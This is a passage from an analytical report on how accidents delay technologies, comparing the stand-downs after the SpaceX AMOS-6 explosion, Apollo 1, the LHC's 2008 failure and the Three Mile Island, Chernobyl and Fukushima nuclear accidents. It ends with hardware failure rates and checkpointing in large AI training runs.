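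The FBI found no foul play in the SpaceX failure. Futurism quotes an October 2016 letter saying there were "no indications to suggest that sabotage or any other criminal activity played a role". By the end of that month, investigators had recreated the failure, and the evidence pointed strongly to the way SpaceX loaded helium, although Fortune (2016) reported that the company had not yet confirmed the root cause.

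SpaceRef's *SpaceX Anomaly Update 2 January 2017* (2017) gives SpaceX's final explanation. Each helium tank had an aluminium liner wrapped in carbon fibre and sat in very cold liquid oxygen. Oxygen could collect in buckles in the liner, under the wrapping, and become trapped when the tank was pressurised. Breaking fibres or friction could then ignite it. The helium was also cold enough to freeze some of the oxygen, which made trapping and ignition more likely. Investigators found buckles in the tanks they recovered.

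Even then, the investigators had several credible explanations for the last step and did not choose among them. SpaceX changed its procedures to prevent all of them, much as NASA had dealt with every condition behind the Apollo fire. The FAA accepted the report and closed the investigation, according to SpaceNews.

Berger says the company pursued the sniper theory for about a month. This probably caused little delay, since other investigators were working on the helium system in the same weeks. A sabotage theory would be more likely to cause a delay if it took engineers away from the real fault, or if police sealed off wreckage that the engineers needed to examine.

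### Telling sabotage from error

Physical evidence is usually better at showing how something broke than whether anyone meant to break it. In September 2008 an electrical joint failed in the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle collider near Geneva. Because the failure destroyed the joint, CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) says that the exact origin of the fault "will always remain speculative". Engineers reproduced similar defects in a laboratory, but only by departing a long way from the correct assembly procedure. A careless worker could have done that, and so in principle could a saboteur. Nothing in CERN's report points to sabotage, but a metallurgist could not have ruled it out from the joint alone, which might have looked the same in either case.

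Undamaged equipment can be more informative, because error becomes more likely when the same flaw turns up in parts that nobody had a reason to attack. The buckles in SpaceX's recovered tanks suggested a design weakness, which a gunman could not have caused. At CERN, new tests on the rest of the machine found two other joints, both inside magnets, with resistances well outside the expected range. The inference is weaker if a saboteur could have tampered with a whole batch at the factory.

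It also helps to know whether the failure can happen in ordinary use. If investigators can recreate it without an attacker, sabotage isn't needed to explain it, but it is still possible. Similarly, if SpaceX's shooting tests showed that a bullet could burst a helium tank, that would mean only that a sniper was possible.

Suspicious details are often less useful than they seem, because investigators who look hard enough will usually find some. A thorough search matters more than the clue that prompted it. Suppose, for illustration, that one launch-pad explosion in a hundred is sabotage, and that investigators notice something odd on a nearby roof in half of the sabotage cases and one in twenty of the others. Seeing something odd then raises the probability of sabotage from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the police search and find nothing, when such a search would find evidence of real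 sabotage nine times out of ten, the probability falls back to about 1 per cent.

Evidence of intent comes mainly from records of what people did and said, such as access logs, work records, messages and interviews. Investigators also need some records that an attacker could not have altered. The control-room displays at Natanz would have been no use, because Stuxnet had falsified them. SpaceX's investigators had debris and ground-based video as well as the rocket's own data.

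Investigators probably won't be able to tell sabotage from error when the failure has destroyed the part that would show the cause, an attack and a mistake would leave the same traces, and nobody kept a reliable record of who had access. Secrecy makes the cause even harder to establish. Iran has never published its centrifuge maintenance records, while the FAA and NASA took part in SpaceX's investigation.

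### Stand-downs compared

The table also includes a second shuttle disaster. *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

| Accident | Cause | Time until return to service | Work that continued | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Probably an electric arc, in a cabin full of oxygen and flammable material | 20 months without crewed flight | Uncrewed test flights | No clear loss, and a safer cabin |
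| *Challenger*, 1986 | Booster seal failed in the cold | 32 months | Redesign and ground tests of the boosters | Far fewer flights a year than NASA had planned |
| *Columbia*, 2003 | Foam damaged the wing | Just under 30 months | Russian flights to the space station | One flight, then another gap of almost a year |
| LHC, 2008 | Faulty electrical joint | 14 months | Tests and new protection in undamaged parts of the ring | About half the design energy for three years |
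| AMOS-6, 2016 | Helium tank failed, probably after trapped oxygen caught fire | 4½ months | Preparations at a launch site in California | Slower helium loading |

SpaceX returned to flight fastest, launching from California on 14 January 2017 (Dooley, 2017, *SpaceX Returns to Flight With Successful Falcon 9 Launch*). Shortly after the explosion, ULA's chief executive had said that rocket companies typically needed nine to twelve months to return to flight, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX returns to flight with its first successful launch*. He ran a rival company, but his figure is a reasonable comparison if he had the history right.

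SpaceX resumed flights quickly partly because it could return to an older procedure. It had loaded helium tanks successfully more than 700 times with similar methods, so it could fly first and redesign the tanks later. NASA could not do the same with Apollo because it had no earlier cabin that was safe. A few days of SpaceX's four-and-a-half-month pause were unrelated to the accident. The company had aimed to launch on 8 January, and The Space Review attributes the last postponement to bad weather and problems at the launch range.

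The date of the first flight after an accident can also make a recovery look more complete than it was. When the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005 to test the repairs, 30 months after *Columbia* was lost, its tank shed a large piece of foam again. NASA did not launch another shuttle until July 2006, so regular flights resumed only after 41 months.

### Apollo and the Moon

NASA at first greatly underestimated how long the Apollo 1 fire would delay crewed flights. In May 1967 its head of crewed flight told the Senate committee that the first mission would fly around March 1968, about a year late. Another official soon changed this to May at the earliest. By January 1968 the committee was expecting a launch in the third or fourth quarter of the year. The redesign had turned out to be a much larger job than NASA first thought. Apollo 7 carried a crew into orbit on 11 October 1968, just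 under 20 months after Apollo 1 had been due to launch.

The Moon landing slipped by much less than crewed flight did. Before the fire, NASA's schedule listed a possible landing before the end of 1968, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, about seven months after the end of that year. Measured against the old schedule, roughly 13 of the 20 months that NASA lost on crewed flight did not delay the landing.

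NASA had used the time for other work the landing required. The Saturn V, the giant rocket for the lunar missions, made a successful first uncrewed flight in late 1967 and flew uncrewed again in April 1968. If these flights went well, NASA planned to launch later practice missions on the Saturn V instead of using two smaller rockets for each, as previously planned. The second version of the Apollo spacecraft, which NASA now chose for all crewed flights, already included many of the changes the board wanted.

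Other parts of the project were late for separate reasons. According to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a NASA review at the end of 1965 found both the spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage behind schedule. The lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, was not ready for the mission planned for December 1968, so NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one. Without the fire, the command module might have been ready months before the rocket or the lander.

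The fire probably delayed the landing by less than seven months, because the old schedule assumed that almost everything would go well, but it is hard to say how much less. The Senate committee lists the Saturn V's postponement from early to late 1967 among the effects of the fire, although the rocket also had other problems. If the fire did delay the rocket, more of the 20 months contributed to the landing's delay.

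The stand-down also gave engineers time to make improvements. NASA's administrator, James Webb, testified that the new cabin included changes that engineers already knew how to make at the time of the fire but could not have introduced without upsetting the whole schedule. Two senators on the committee, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, were disturbed that serious weaknesses in management and quality control might never have come to light without the disaster. If one of those weaknesses would have caused a fire on a later mission, the 1967 accident may have brought the landing forward. This can't be established from the records, but the possibility is a good reason not to count all 20 months as lost.

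The Soviet programme is a poor baseline because it also stopped crewed flights, from the Soyuz 1 crash that killed a cosmonaut in April 1967 until October 1968. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, and no rival was close behind Apollo, so any delay to Apollo also delayed the first landing.

### The collider's lost energy

The LHC's beams travel through a ring of superconducting magnets. Liquid helium keeps the magnets cold enough to carry huge currents without resistance. When the joint failed, helium escaped into the casing around the magnets faster than the safety valves could release it, and the pressure pushed magnets off their supports. CERN had to remove 53 magnets and found chips of insulation along long stretches of the beam pipe.

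The delay would have been much longer without spare parts. By December 2008 CERN had decided to rebuild 39 of the magnets with new cores, which it already had in stock. It also planned to increase the total area of the helium release openings fortyfold and to run about 160 kilometres of cable for a new warning system. Some of this work was meant to prevent another accident, so an estimate based only on the broken magnets would have put the restart too early.

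CERN's forecasts slipped, as NASA's had. In October 2008, CERN Courier's *Incident in sector 3-4 of the LHC* (2008) gave early spring 2009 as the expected restart date for the accelerators. The December report projected that the damaged section would not be ready for power until the end of June, and by January CERN had moved the restart to the summer, according to CERN Courier's *Mobilizing for the LHC* (2009). Beams circulated again on 20 November 2009, 14 months after the failure. The failure caused only part of that downtime, because CERN would have shut the machine for maintenance in the winter of 2008–09 anyway.

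The accident kept the LHC below its planned energy for much longer than the 14 months it was shut down. CERN designed the machine for 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per beam, and in September 2008 its engineers were preparing to reach 5 TeV before the end of the year. After the accident, the machine ran at 3.5 TeV in 2010 and 2011 and at 4 TeV in 2012. It then closed for about two years, mainly so that engineers could rework the joints, and reached 6.5 TeV in 2015, more than six years after it was due to reach 5 TeV.

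How much this mattered depends on what physicists wanted to find. They discovered the Higgs boson, the particle they most hoped the LHC would reveal, in 2012 with beams of 4 TeV or less. More energetic collisions produce the particle more often, so the lower energy probably delayed that discovery somewhat, but by far less than six years. Physicists could not look for particles too heavy to appear at 4 TeV until the beam energy was raised.

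CERN chose to restart the machine at lower energy. It could have repaired all the joints first, which would have made the restart much later but probably allowed higher energies sooner. Managers can often shorten a stand-down by accepting lower performance, so the length of the stand-down alone is a poor way to compare two accidents.

It is also debatable whether the accident caused the low-energy years. In December 2008 CERN believed that it had found no other abnormal joints among those its workers had made in the tunnel. Measurements in 2009 then revealed weak connections in the copper around many joints, which could have made high currents dangerous. These weaknesses existed before the accident, so if engineers had discovered them in August 2008, CERN would still have had to choose between running at low energy and stopping for repairs. The low-energy years therefore resulted mostly from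 the faulty construction, and the accident itself caused the delay while CERN repaired the wrecked magnets and made the ring safe.

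## What statistical studies show about a field after an accident

CERN has only one large collider, so when it stopped, everyone who needed its collisions had to wait. The nuclear industry has hundreds of reactors in about thirty countries, so an accident at one need not stop work on the rest. Economists and engineers have tried to measure how much accidents hold back work on other reactors, using records of when utilities ordered reactors, how long they took to build and how much they cost.

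Most of this research concerns three nuclear accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Reactors had been supplying electricity since the 1950s, so these accidents could delay the spread of nuclear power and the arrival of better designs, but not the technology's first arrival.

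### Two ways to compare

The simplest method compares a field before and after the accident. Suppose a country opened ten reactors in the five years before an accident and four in the five years after it. This method attributes the drop of six to the accident, which assumes that the country would otherwise have opened another ten.

Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the Three Mile Island accident as a "natural experiment", an event outside the researchers' control that suddenly changes one thing. They say the accident brought a sudden, unexpected and permanent increase in the intensity of American safety regulation. The surprise makes a before-and-after comparison more useful, because utilities could not have adjusted their plans in advance. But other things may have changed in the same year, and the comparison would count those changes as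 effects of the accident too.

A comparison group can help separate the accident's effect from other causes. Suppose a similar country that had no accident opened ten reactors in the first five years and seven in the next five. Something other than the accident presumably reduced openings by three in both countries, so the accident explains the other three in the country where it happened. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the accident, openings in both countries would have changed by the same number, and that the accident did not affect the second country.

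The last assumption is hard to defend for nuclear accidents, because an accident in one country also frightens people in others. If news of the accident made the second country cancel two reactors, that country would have opened nine without the accident, so the true loss in the first country is five reactors instead of three. When an accident also harms the comparison group, the comparison understates the damage.

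### Three Mile Island and the unfinished plants

Three Mile Island most clearly affected plants that were already under construction. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* plots 91 American reactors in the order their construction began. For those being built at the time of the accident, construction times rose to roughly 13 to 17 years, and costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. The quickest plants begun between 1966 and 1972 had taken about five years.

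The cost figures come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus argued from these figures that costs went "through the roof" for the plants under construction in 1979, about a third of the American fleet, and that the United States stopped building reactors as a result while the rest of the world continued.

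France is an informal comparison group. It was building many reactors in the same years without an accident, and its costs rose much less. But France had a single national utility that often repeated a design, while the American industry was divided among many owners, so the two countries' costs might have diverged even without the accident.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) also object to the French data in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. The figures come from the national auditors, who left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and averaged reactors in pairs, which hides differences between them. Koomey and colleagues put the full cost of the French programme at €106 billion, including interest, against the €73 billion that Lovering and colleagues used. The higher total makes the French comparison less secure, though it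 does not by itself mean that costs rose faster.

Their other main objection, which matters more for measuring delay, is that Lovering and colleagues use "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant had been built in one night. If an owner borrows $4 billion at 10 per cent to build a plant, and spends it in equal amounts at the end of each year, the debt when the plant opens is about $5.1 billion after six years of construction and about $7.1 billion after twelve. The overnight cost is $4 billion in both cases, so it leaves out the $2 billion that the delay added.

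The two sides agree on more than the tone of their papers suggests. Koomey and colleagues accept that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs through stricter regulation and longer construction. They also point out that in Lovering and colleagues' own figures, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in every country studied except South Korea. Most of those countries had no comparable accident, so American costs would probably have risen somewhat without Three Mile Island.

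### The orders that had already stopped

The claim that the accident ended American reactor building is much weaker. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) examines records of orders, construction permits and cancellations. New orders had fallen to a very low level before the accident, and the last one came in 1978. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 per cent of all cancellations came before 1979.

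Utilities had good reasons to stop ordering new plants. Until the early 1970s American demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3 per cent a year. Utilities normally aim to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need to meet peak demand. They had 35 per cent more in 1975, and the surplus stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984. Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, which particularly hurt utilities that were partway through building expensive plants.

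Costs had also been rising for years. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report from March 1968 that recorded increases. Builders had rushed from small reactors to much larger ones with little experience of either, and they began building some plants with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

The delay from Three Mile Island depends heavily on whether an analyst considers the plants under construction or the whole industry. For a half-built plant, the baseline is the time it would have taken under the old rules, and the accident probably added years. For the industry, the baseline is the number of new reactors that utilities would have ordered in the 1980s without the accident. Judging by the years just before the accident, that number was close to zero.

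The accident could still have prevented a revival. Without Three Mile Island, a utility might have ordered a reactor in 1985 if demand had recovered. Koomey and Hultman think this unlikely, partly because a 1978 law opened the power market to independent producers, so utilities could avoid building large plants themselves. They also admit that probably nobody will ever know exactly how much blame the accident deserves.

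Both new safety rules and weak demand could explain even the long construction times. Plants begun in 1973 and 1974 took the longest to build, and by 1979 they would have been far enough along for new rules to force expensive changes. Plants begun a little later took less time and were presumably easier to alter. That pattern fits a regulatory cause, but a utility with too much capacity and a loan at 20 per cent might also choose to slow construction, and some did. Koomey and Hultman suggest comparing states where demand held up with states where it did not. If plants were equally late in both, the slump in demand would be a poor explanation.

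### What happened on the building sites

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, calculated how much steel and concrete workers at American nuclear sites installed per hour. The rate dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980. Productivity also fell in American construction generally, by about 14 per cent over the period they studied, but it fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction.

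This comparison is better than the one with France, because other builders faced the same economy and labour market but did not have nuclear inspectors on site. The timing is also hard to explain by a slump in demand that had begun in 1974. The comparison is probably the best statistical evidence that the accident itself slowed the work.

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American safety regulator, required builders to document their work in much more detail. It also posted resident inspectors at the sites in the same period. But safety checks were only one cause of delay. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management. Missing materials and tools accounted for 27 per cent of the wasted time, and crews also got in one another's way.

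Eash-Gates and colleagues also broke down the cost of a standard plant into 61 items. The reactor design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, and 72 per cent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. People spent more on organising, checking and redoing the work, as one would expect if the rules kept changing during construction. However, the period begins three years before the accident, so the accident cannot have caused all of this increase.

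The researchers also estimated how much each cause contributed to the increase for the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, between 1976 and 2017. Direct interference from safety staff and design changes each accounted for about 30 per cent. Most of the rest came from a general decline in performance on site, for instance because of low morale. These shares depend on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change. They are also a poor guide to the effect of Three Mile Island, because four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, when a new design required a steel shell five times as thick.

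### Chernobyl and the 389 missing reactors

Chernobyl was a far worse accident. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) give the most ambitious estimate of its effect in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft. They conclude that the world has 389 fewer reactors because of the accident, which is more than the 363 that were in operation in 1985.

Makarin and colleagues studied 34 countries that have at some point built a nuclear plant. For each country and year, they recorded the change in the number of operating reactors, and they tested whether that change was smaller after Chernobyl. The calculation allows for permanent differences between countries, and some versions also allow for national income or for each country's own long-term trend. The table gives the estimated effect of Chernobyl on the yearly change, in reactors per country. The last column multiplies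 the effect for all countries by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives their figure of 389 reactors.

| Version | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries | Reactors missing after 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.30 | −0.70 | +0.01 | 389 |
| Allowing for income | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 | about 880 |
| Allowing for national trends | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 | about 790 |

The published total is thus the lowest of three. The versions also differ on which countries lost the reactors. In the basic version, democracies lost all of them, but allowing for national trends puts about a quarter of the loss in other countries.

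This is a before-and-after comparison. Chernobyl happened on the same day for everyone, so the calculation cannot separate its effect from those of other worldwide changes in the mid-1980s, such as changes in fuel prices or demand growth. The estimates look precise because the sample contains about 2,000 observations, but they all describe the aftermath of one accident.

The number of operating reactors also responds slowly to planners' decisions. Even a plant built quickly takes about five years, so almost any reactor that opened before 1991 was under construction before Chernobyl. Yet growth dropped immediately in 1986. Decisions after the accident not to start new reactors cannot explain that drop, which must have come from slower work on unfinished plants, closures, or a fall in orders some years earlier.

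An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), favours the first of these, attributing the reduction to longer construction delays in democracies. That fits the timing, but if a plant is only delayed by four years, growth should pick up again when it opens. For delays to lead to hundreds of missing reactors, owners must have given up on many plants or never ordered the ones that would have followed.

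The third explanation is the most convincing for the United States. Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend and conclude that Chernobyl prevented 173 American reactors, more than two-fifths of the worldwide total they estimate. But American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, eight years before the accident. The number of operating reactors kept rising into the 1980s because builders were finishing plants from the early 1970s, and it was bound to level off once they had finished. Chernobyl could have prevented 173 reactors only if utilities would otherwise have started ordering again on a huge scale.

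The same lag makes Three Mile Island look less harmful than it was. Makarin and colleagues note that American reactor numbers grew quickly despite the 1979 accident, but those reactors were already on order when it happened. Measured by orders, the decline began around 1974, before either accident.

Chernobyl did reduce support for nuclear power in Finland, where the share of people with a positive view fell from 35 to 22 per cent soon afterwards and the share with a negative view rose from 32 to 44 per cent. The accident may well have stopped some countries from ordering reactors, and a country-by-country study of construction starts would give a better estimate of how many. The figure of 389 is best treated as the gap between what happened and what would have happened if the boom years had continued, and Chernobyl is one of several reasons for it.

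Makarin and colleagues use the total to estimate the harm from burning fossil fuels in place of the missing reactors. They calculate that the resulting air pollution caused the loss of 318 million years of life, but warn readers not to take the number literally. If Chernobyl accounts for only a fifth of the gap, the loss due to the accident would still be about 64 million years.

### Opponents who used the accident

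Makarin and colleagues have stronger evidence about how an accident affects politics, because there they can use comparison groups. Britain's miners lost an eleven-month strike in 1985, and the government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. Mining unions openly sponsored some members of Parliament (MPs). The researchers sorted parliamentary speeches from 1983 to 1989 and compared the sponsored MPs with other MPs.

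Before Chernobyl, the sponsored MPs and other MPs attacked nuclear power about equally often. Afterwards the sponsored MPs increased their attacks more than other MPs did, by about three speeches every two years. This was a large change, since the average MP gave one such speech every four years. The sponsored MPs did not talk more about hospitals or health in general, so a new concern for public safety is unlikely to explain the increase. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar increase.

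The increase began mainly in 1987, several months after the accident, as a general election approached. The miners' allies may have been waiting for an occasion to use the argument, and the election may have mattered as much as the accident. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so the speeches are evidence that opponents cited the accident, but not that they stopped any plants.

In the United States, fossil-fuel firms increased their campaign donations relative to other companies by about 40 per cent in the 1986 election cycle and by 49 per cent over the next decade, although both estimates are statistically weak. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress voted against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money, especially on close votes. These results suggest that an accident can lengthen a delay by giving a technology's rivals a better argument, but they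 don't show by how much.

After Chernobyl, reactors in democracies became on average nearly four years older relative to those in other countries. Owners kept old plants running because they had no new ones to replace them, and older reactors have more safety incidents. An accident can therefore make a technology more dangerous by delaying safer versions of it. Part of the age difference, however, exists because countries such as China started their nuclear programmes late and so had newer reactors.

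### Fukushima

Fukushima first affected existing reactors. World nuclear capacity fell from 370 gigawatts in 2010 to below 350 in 2013, mainly because countries such as Japan cut back, according to GZERO Media (2026). Japan mothballed 50 reactors, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power*. Japan lost a great deal of electricity as a result, but mothballed reactors can restart, so the lost output is a poor measure of how long the accident delayed new ones.

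Countries reacted very differently to the Fukushima accident. Germany brought forward its existing commitment to abandon nuclear power, while China kept building reactors. In the United States, the accident and the discovery of cheap gas came at about the same time and together stalled a small revival. A before-and-after comparison of American orders would therefore overstate Fukushima's effect by including that of the gas. In opinion polls, American support for nuclear power fell from 62 per cent in 2010 to 44 per cent in 2016, but cheap gas may have contributed to that fall too, by making reactors seem less necessary.

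Germany's reactors were going to close even without the Fukushima accident, which changed only the dates. The accident's effect should therefore be measured in years of early closure. Counting every reactor as a loss due to Fukushima would greatly overstate the effect.

New plants have also become slower to build and more expensive. Imperial College London's *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever* describes a study of projects between 1955 and 2016 that included the cost of delay, which the overnight figures leave out. The study found that costs rose, particularly for projects since 2010, and the lead author attributed much of the rise to safety and regulatory requirements after Fukushima. But costs have a long history of rising, so some of the increase probably began before the accident.

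The pattern across countries suggests that an accident's effect depends largely on what a government already wanted to do. China now has 61 reactors and nearly 40 more under construction, according to PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power*. By 2026 the president of the European Commission was calling Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake".

### Technologies that stalled without an accident

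If social attitudes can stop a technology on their own, people may blame an accident for a delay that would have happened anyway. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue or pursued slowly. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three cases that Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger researched.

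Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented most research on it, without a disaster prompting them to. Paul Crutzen, an influential scientist, did much to encourage research. After he published a paper on the subject in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

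The second case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks they might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines. Opponents often cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. That mistreatment was deliberate, not accidental, but it has affected attitudes to medical research for decades.

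Nuclear power is the third case, and the effects of past accidents and social attitudes are hard to separate. Korzekwa offers two explanations for why opponents mention disasters so often. The disasters may have turned people against the technology, or people who already disliked it may find them convenient to cite. He does not know how to tell how much each contributes. The Finnish polls fit the first explanation, and the British MPs fit the second fairly well.

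The dates suggest that attitudes and regulation affected nuclear power before the accidents did. Korzekwa writes that reactors were getting cheaper until regulation and public opposition reversed the trend in about 1970, nine years before Three Mile Island. He also writes that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive. Regulation would then account for nine-tenths of the price of a plant, which is hard to reconcile with Eash-Gates and colleagues' finding that poor site management and design changes, as well as safety rules, contributed to the increase.

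He also argues that an unpopular technology improves more slowly because builders complete fewer plants and have fewer chances to learn, which would turn a temporary fall in orders into a lasting delay. American experience gives this argument little support. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked at four standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Either the builders of those designs were not learning in the usual way, or changing rules and poor management outweighed what they learned.

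China may be a better test of whether steady building makes reactors cheaper. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* reports that construction costs there have declined, and that China is the only country to have expanded its reactor fleet steadily and on a large scale over the past two decades. If steady building does reduce costs, the countries that stopped lost knowledge as well as electricity, and their delay continued after they decided to build again.

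Korzekwa expects social norms to constrain AI too, but perhaps less effectively. People can see when someone is building a nuclear plant, but a data centre training a powerful AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. The taboo on geoengineering also took hold when few scientists worked on the subject, whereas many people have already built careers in AI.

### The accidents nobody remembers

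Korzekwa's cases can show that valuable technologies sometimes stall, but not how often. The sample has selection bias because the project looked for technologies that had stalled.

Memory is selective in the same way. Suppose twenty fields each have a serious accident, after which four stall and sixteen recover within a year or two. Decades later, most people can name all four stalled fields but only two that recovered. Because four of the six cases they remember ended badly, they may conclude that an accident usually stops a technology, when the true rate is one in five.

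Some of the recoveries that people have forgotten were in spaceflight and particle physics. SpaceX was flying again less than five months after its 2016 explosion, and few people would now list rockets among the technologies that accidents have held back. They mention nuclear power far more often. Makarin and colleagues count three meltdowns in its history, so even the most careful study of them covers only three events in one unusual industry. Reactors are huge and take years to build, and the public associates them with bombs. A field with smaller and cheaper products might recover much faster.

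Selection also biases the data within nuclear power. Only finished reactors have a final cost and construction time, and American utilities cancelled more than half of the reactors they ordered. The cancelled plants probably included many of the most troubled ones, so a study of completed reactors may understate how much an accident delayed construction. Remembering only the fields that stalled has the opposite effect, exaggerating the harm from accidents.

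To find out how often accidents stall a field, researchers would need to decide what counts as a serious accident, list the accidents that qualify, and only then look up what happened next. If they relied on news coverage to judge seriousness, they would bring back the same bias, since an accident tends to become famous partly because of the trouble that follows it.

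## What engineering records show about AI training

AI companies keep better records of failures than most industries because their computers log them automatically, including the many small ones that nobody would otherwise remember. A company training a large model runs thousands of chips together for weeks or months, and something breaks several times a day. Engineers at Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have published failure counts from some of their training runs. The companies choose which runs to write about and probably leave out the worst, but the count of crashes within each run should be close to complete.

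### Why one failed chip stops thousands

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. Companies divide the work among graphics processing units (GPUs), so that each handles part of the data or part of the model. At the end of every step the GPUs combine their results, and none can start the next step until all have finished, so if one GPU fails, the rest have to wait.

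In most systems, a hardware failure forces the whole training job to restart. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training an open model on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use, swapped one in after each hardware failure and relaunched the job.

Failures become more frequent as a job uses more parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each link between a GPU and the network lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will probably have its first link failure in less than half an hour (five years divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes).

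To limit the loss, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and whatever else the job needs to resume. After a failure, the job loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that recovery can be slow because checkpoints are very large and often travel over a slower network than the one used for training, and because the GPUs must re-establish their connections before they can load anything.

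### How often to save

Frequent saves reduce the work that a job has to repeat after a failure, but each save also takes time. Let C be the time to save, τ the interval between saves, R the time to restart and M the average time between failures. The share of time lost is approximately

C/τ + (τ/2 + R)/M

The first term is the time spent saving. On average, a failure happens once in every period M and falls halfway between two saves, so it adds τ/2 of repeated work plus the restart time. The total is smallest when saving and repeated work take the same amount of time, so the best interval is √(2CM). The restart time does not affect it, because a restart takes equally long however recent the last save was. The approximation works well only when the losses are fairly small.

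*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a model it trained on about 16,000 GPUs, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every 3.1 hours. If a save takes 6 seconds and a restart takes 10 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 6 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work would then each take 1.6 per cent of the time and restarts 5.4 per cent, for a total of almost 9 per cent. A run with 90 days of useful work would take about 99 days, though a manager who had planned for 99 would record no delay.

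If the job saved only every 30 minutes, it would lose about 14 per cent of its time, and the same run would take 104 days. But once the interval between saves is near its best value, most of the remaining loss comes from restarts, and engineers gain more by speeding those up.

The assumed times for saving and recovery are realistic. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, found that one common method of saving progress paused training for about 7 to 13 seconds, and that recovery at around 10,000 GPUs often took more than 10 minutes. The result also fits Meta's figure of over 90 per cent for Llama 3's effective training time, which is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that it keeps.

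Meta recorded 466 interruptions while training Llama 3, or about one every 2.78 hours. It had planned 47 of them, and it attributed about 78 per cent of the rest to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out at about one hardware interruption every four hours. Wan and colleagues mistakenly give the 2.78-hour figure as the rate of hardware failures.

### How the records have changed since Llama 3

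More recent runs have lost less time, except at the largest scale. The table compares the runs and shows how long 90 days of useful work would take in each.

| Run | GPUs | Average time between failures | Effective training time | Days for 90 days of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | About 16,000 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% | Under 100 |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | About 14 hours | Up to 97% | 93 |
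| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% | 93–95 |
| Meta, whole job restarts | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% | 205 |
| Meta, only the failed part restarts | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% | 113 |

ByteDance's figure comes from a system called ByteRobust, which reduces all three kinds of loss. It saves after every step while slowing the job by less than 1 per cent, so a failure leaves very little work to repeat. It keeps spare machines checked and ready. It also removes suspect machines without first working out which are faulty. In a 9,600-GPU job, it may remove eight machines when only one or two are broken, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a search would waste more computing time. For the most common error, these methods cut the average repair time from almost nine minutes to about one and a half.

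*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in Meta's later training job. If Llama 3's servers had the usual eight GPUs each, its rate was 3.8, so the rate fell by about 40 per cent. Faults in the GPUs' computing parts used to be the leading cause, and engineers reduced them by fixing particular problems and quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

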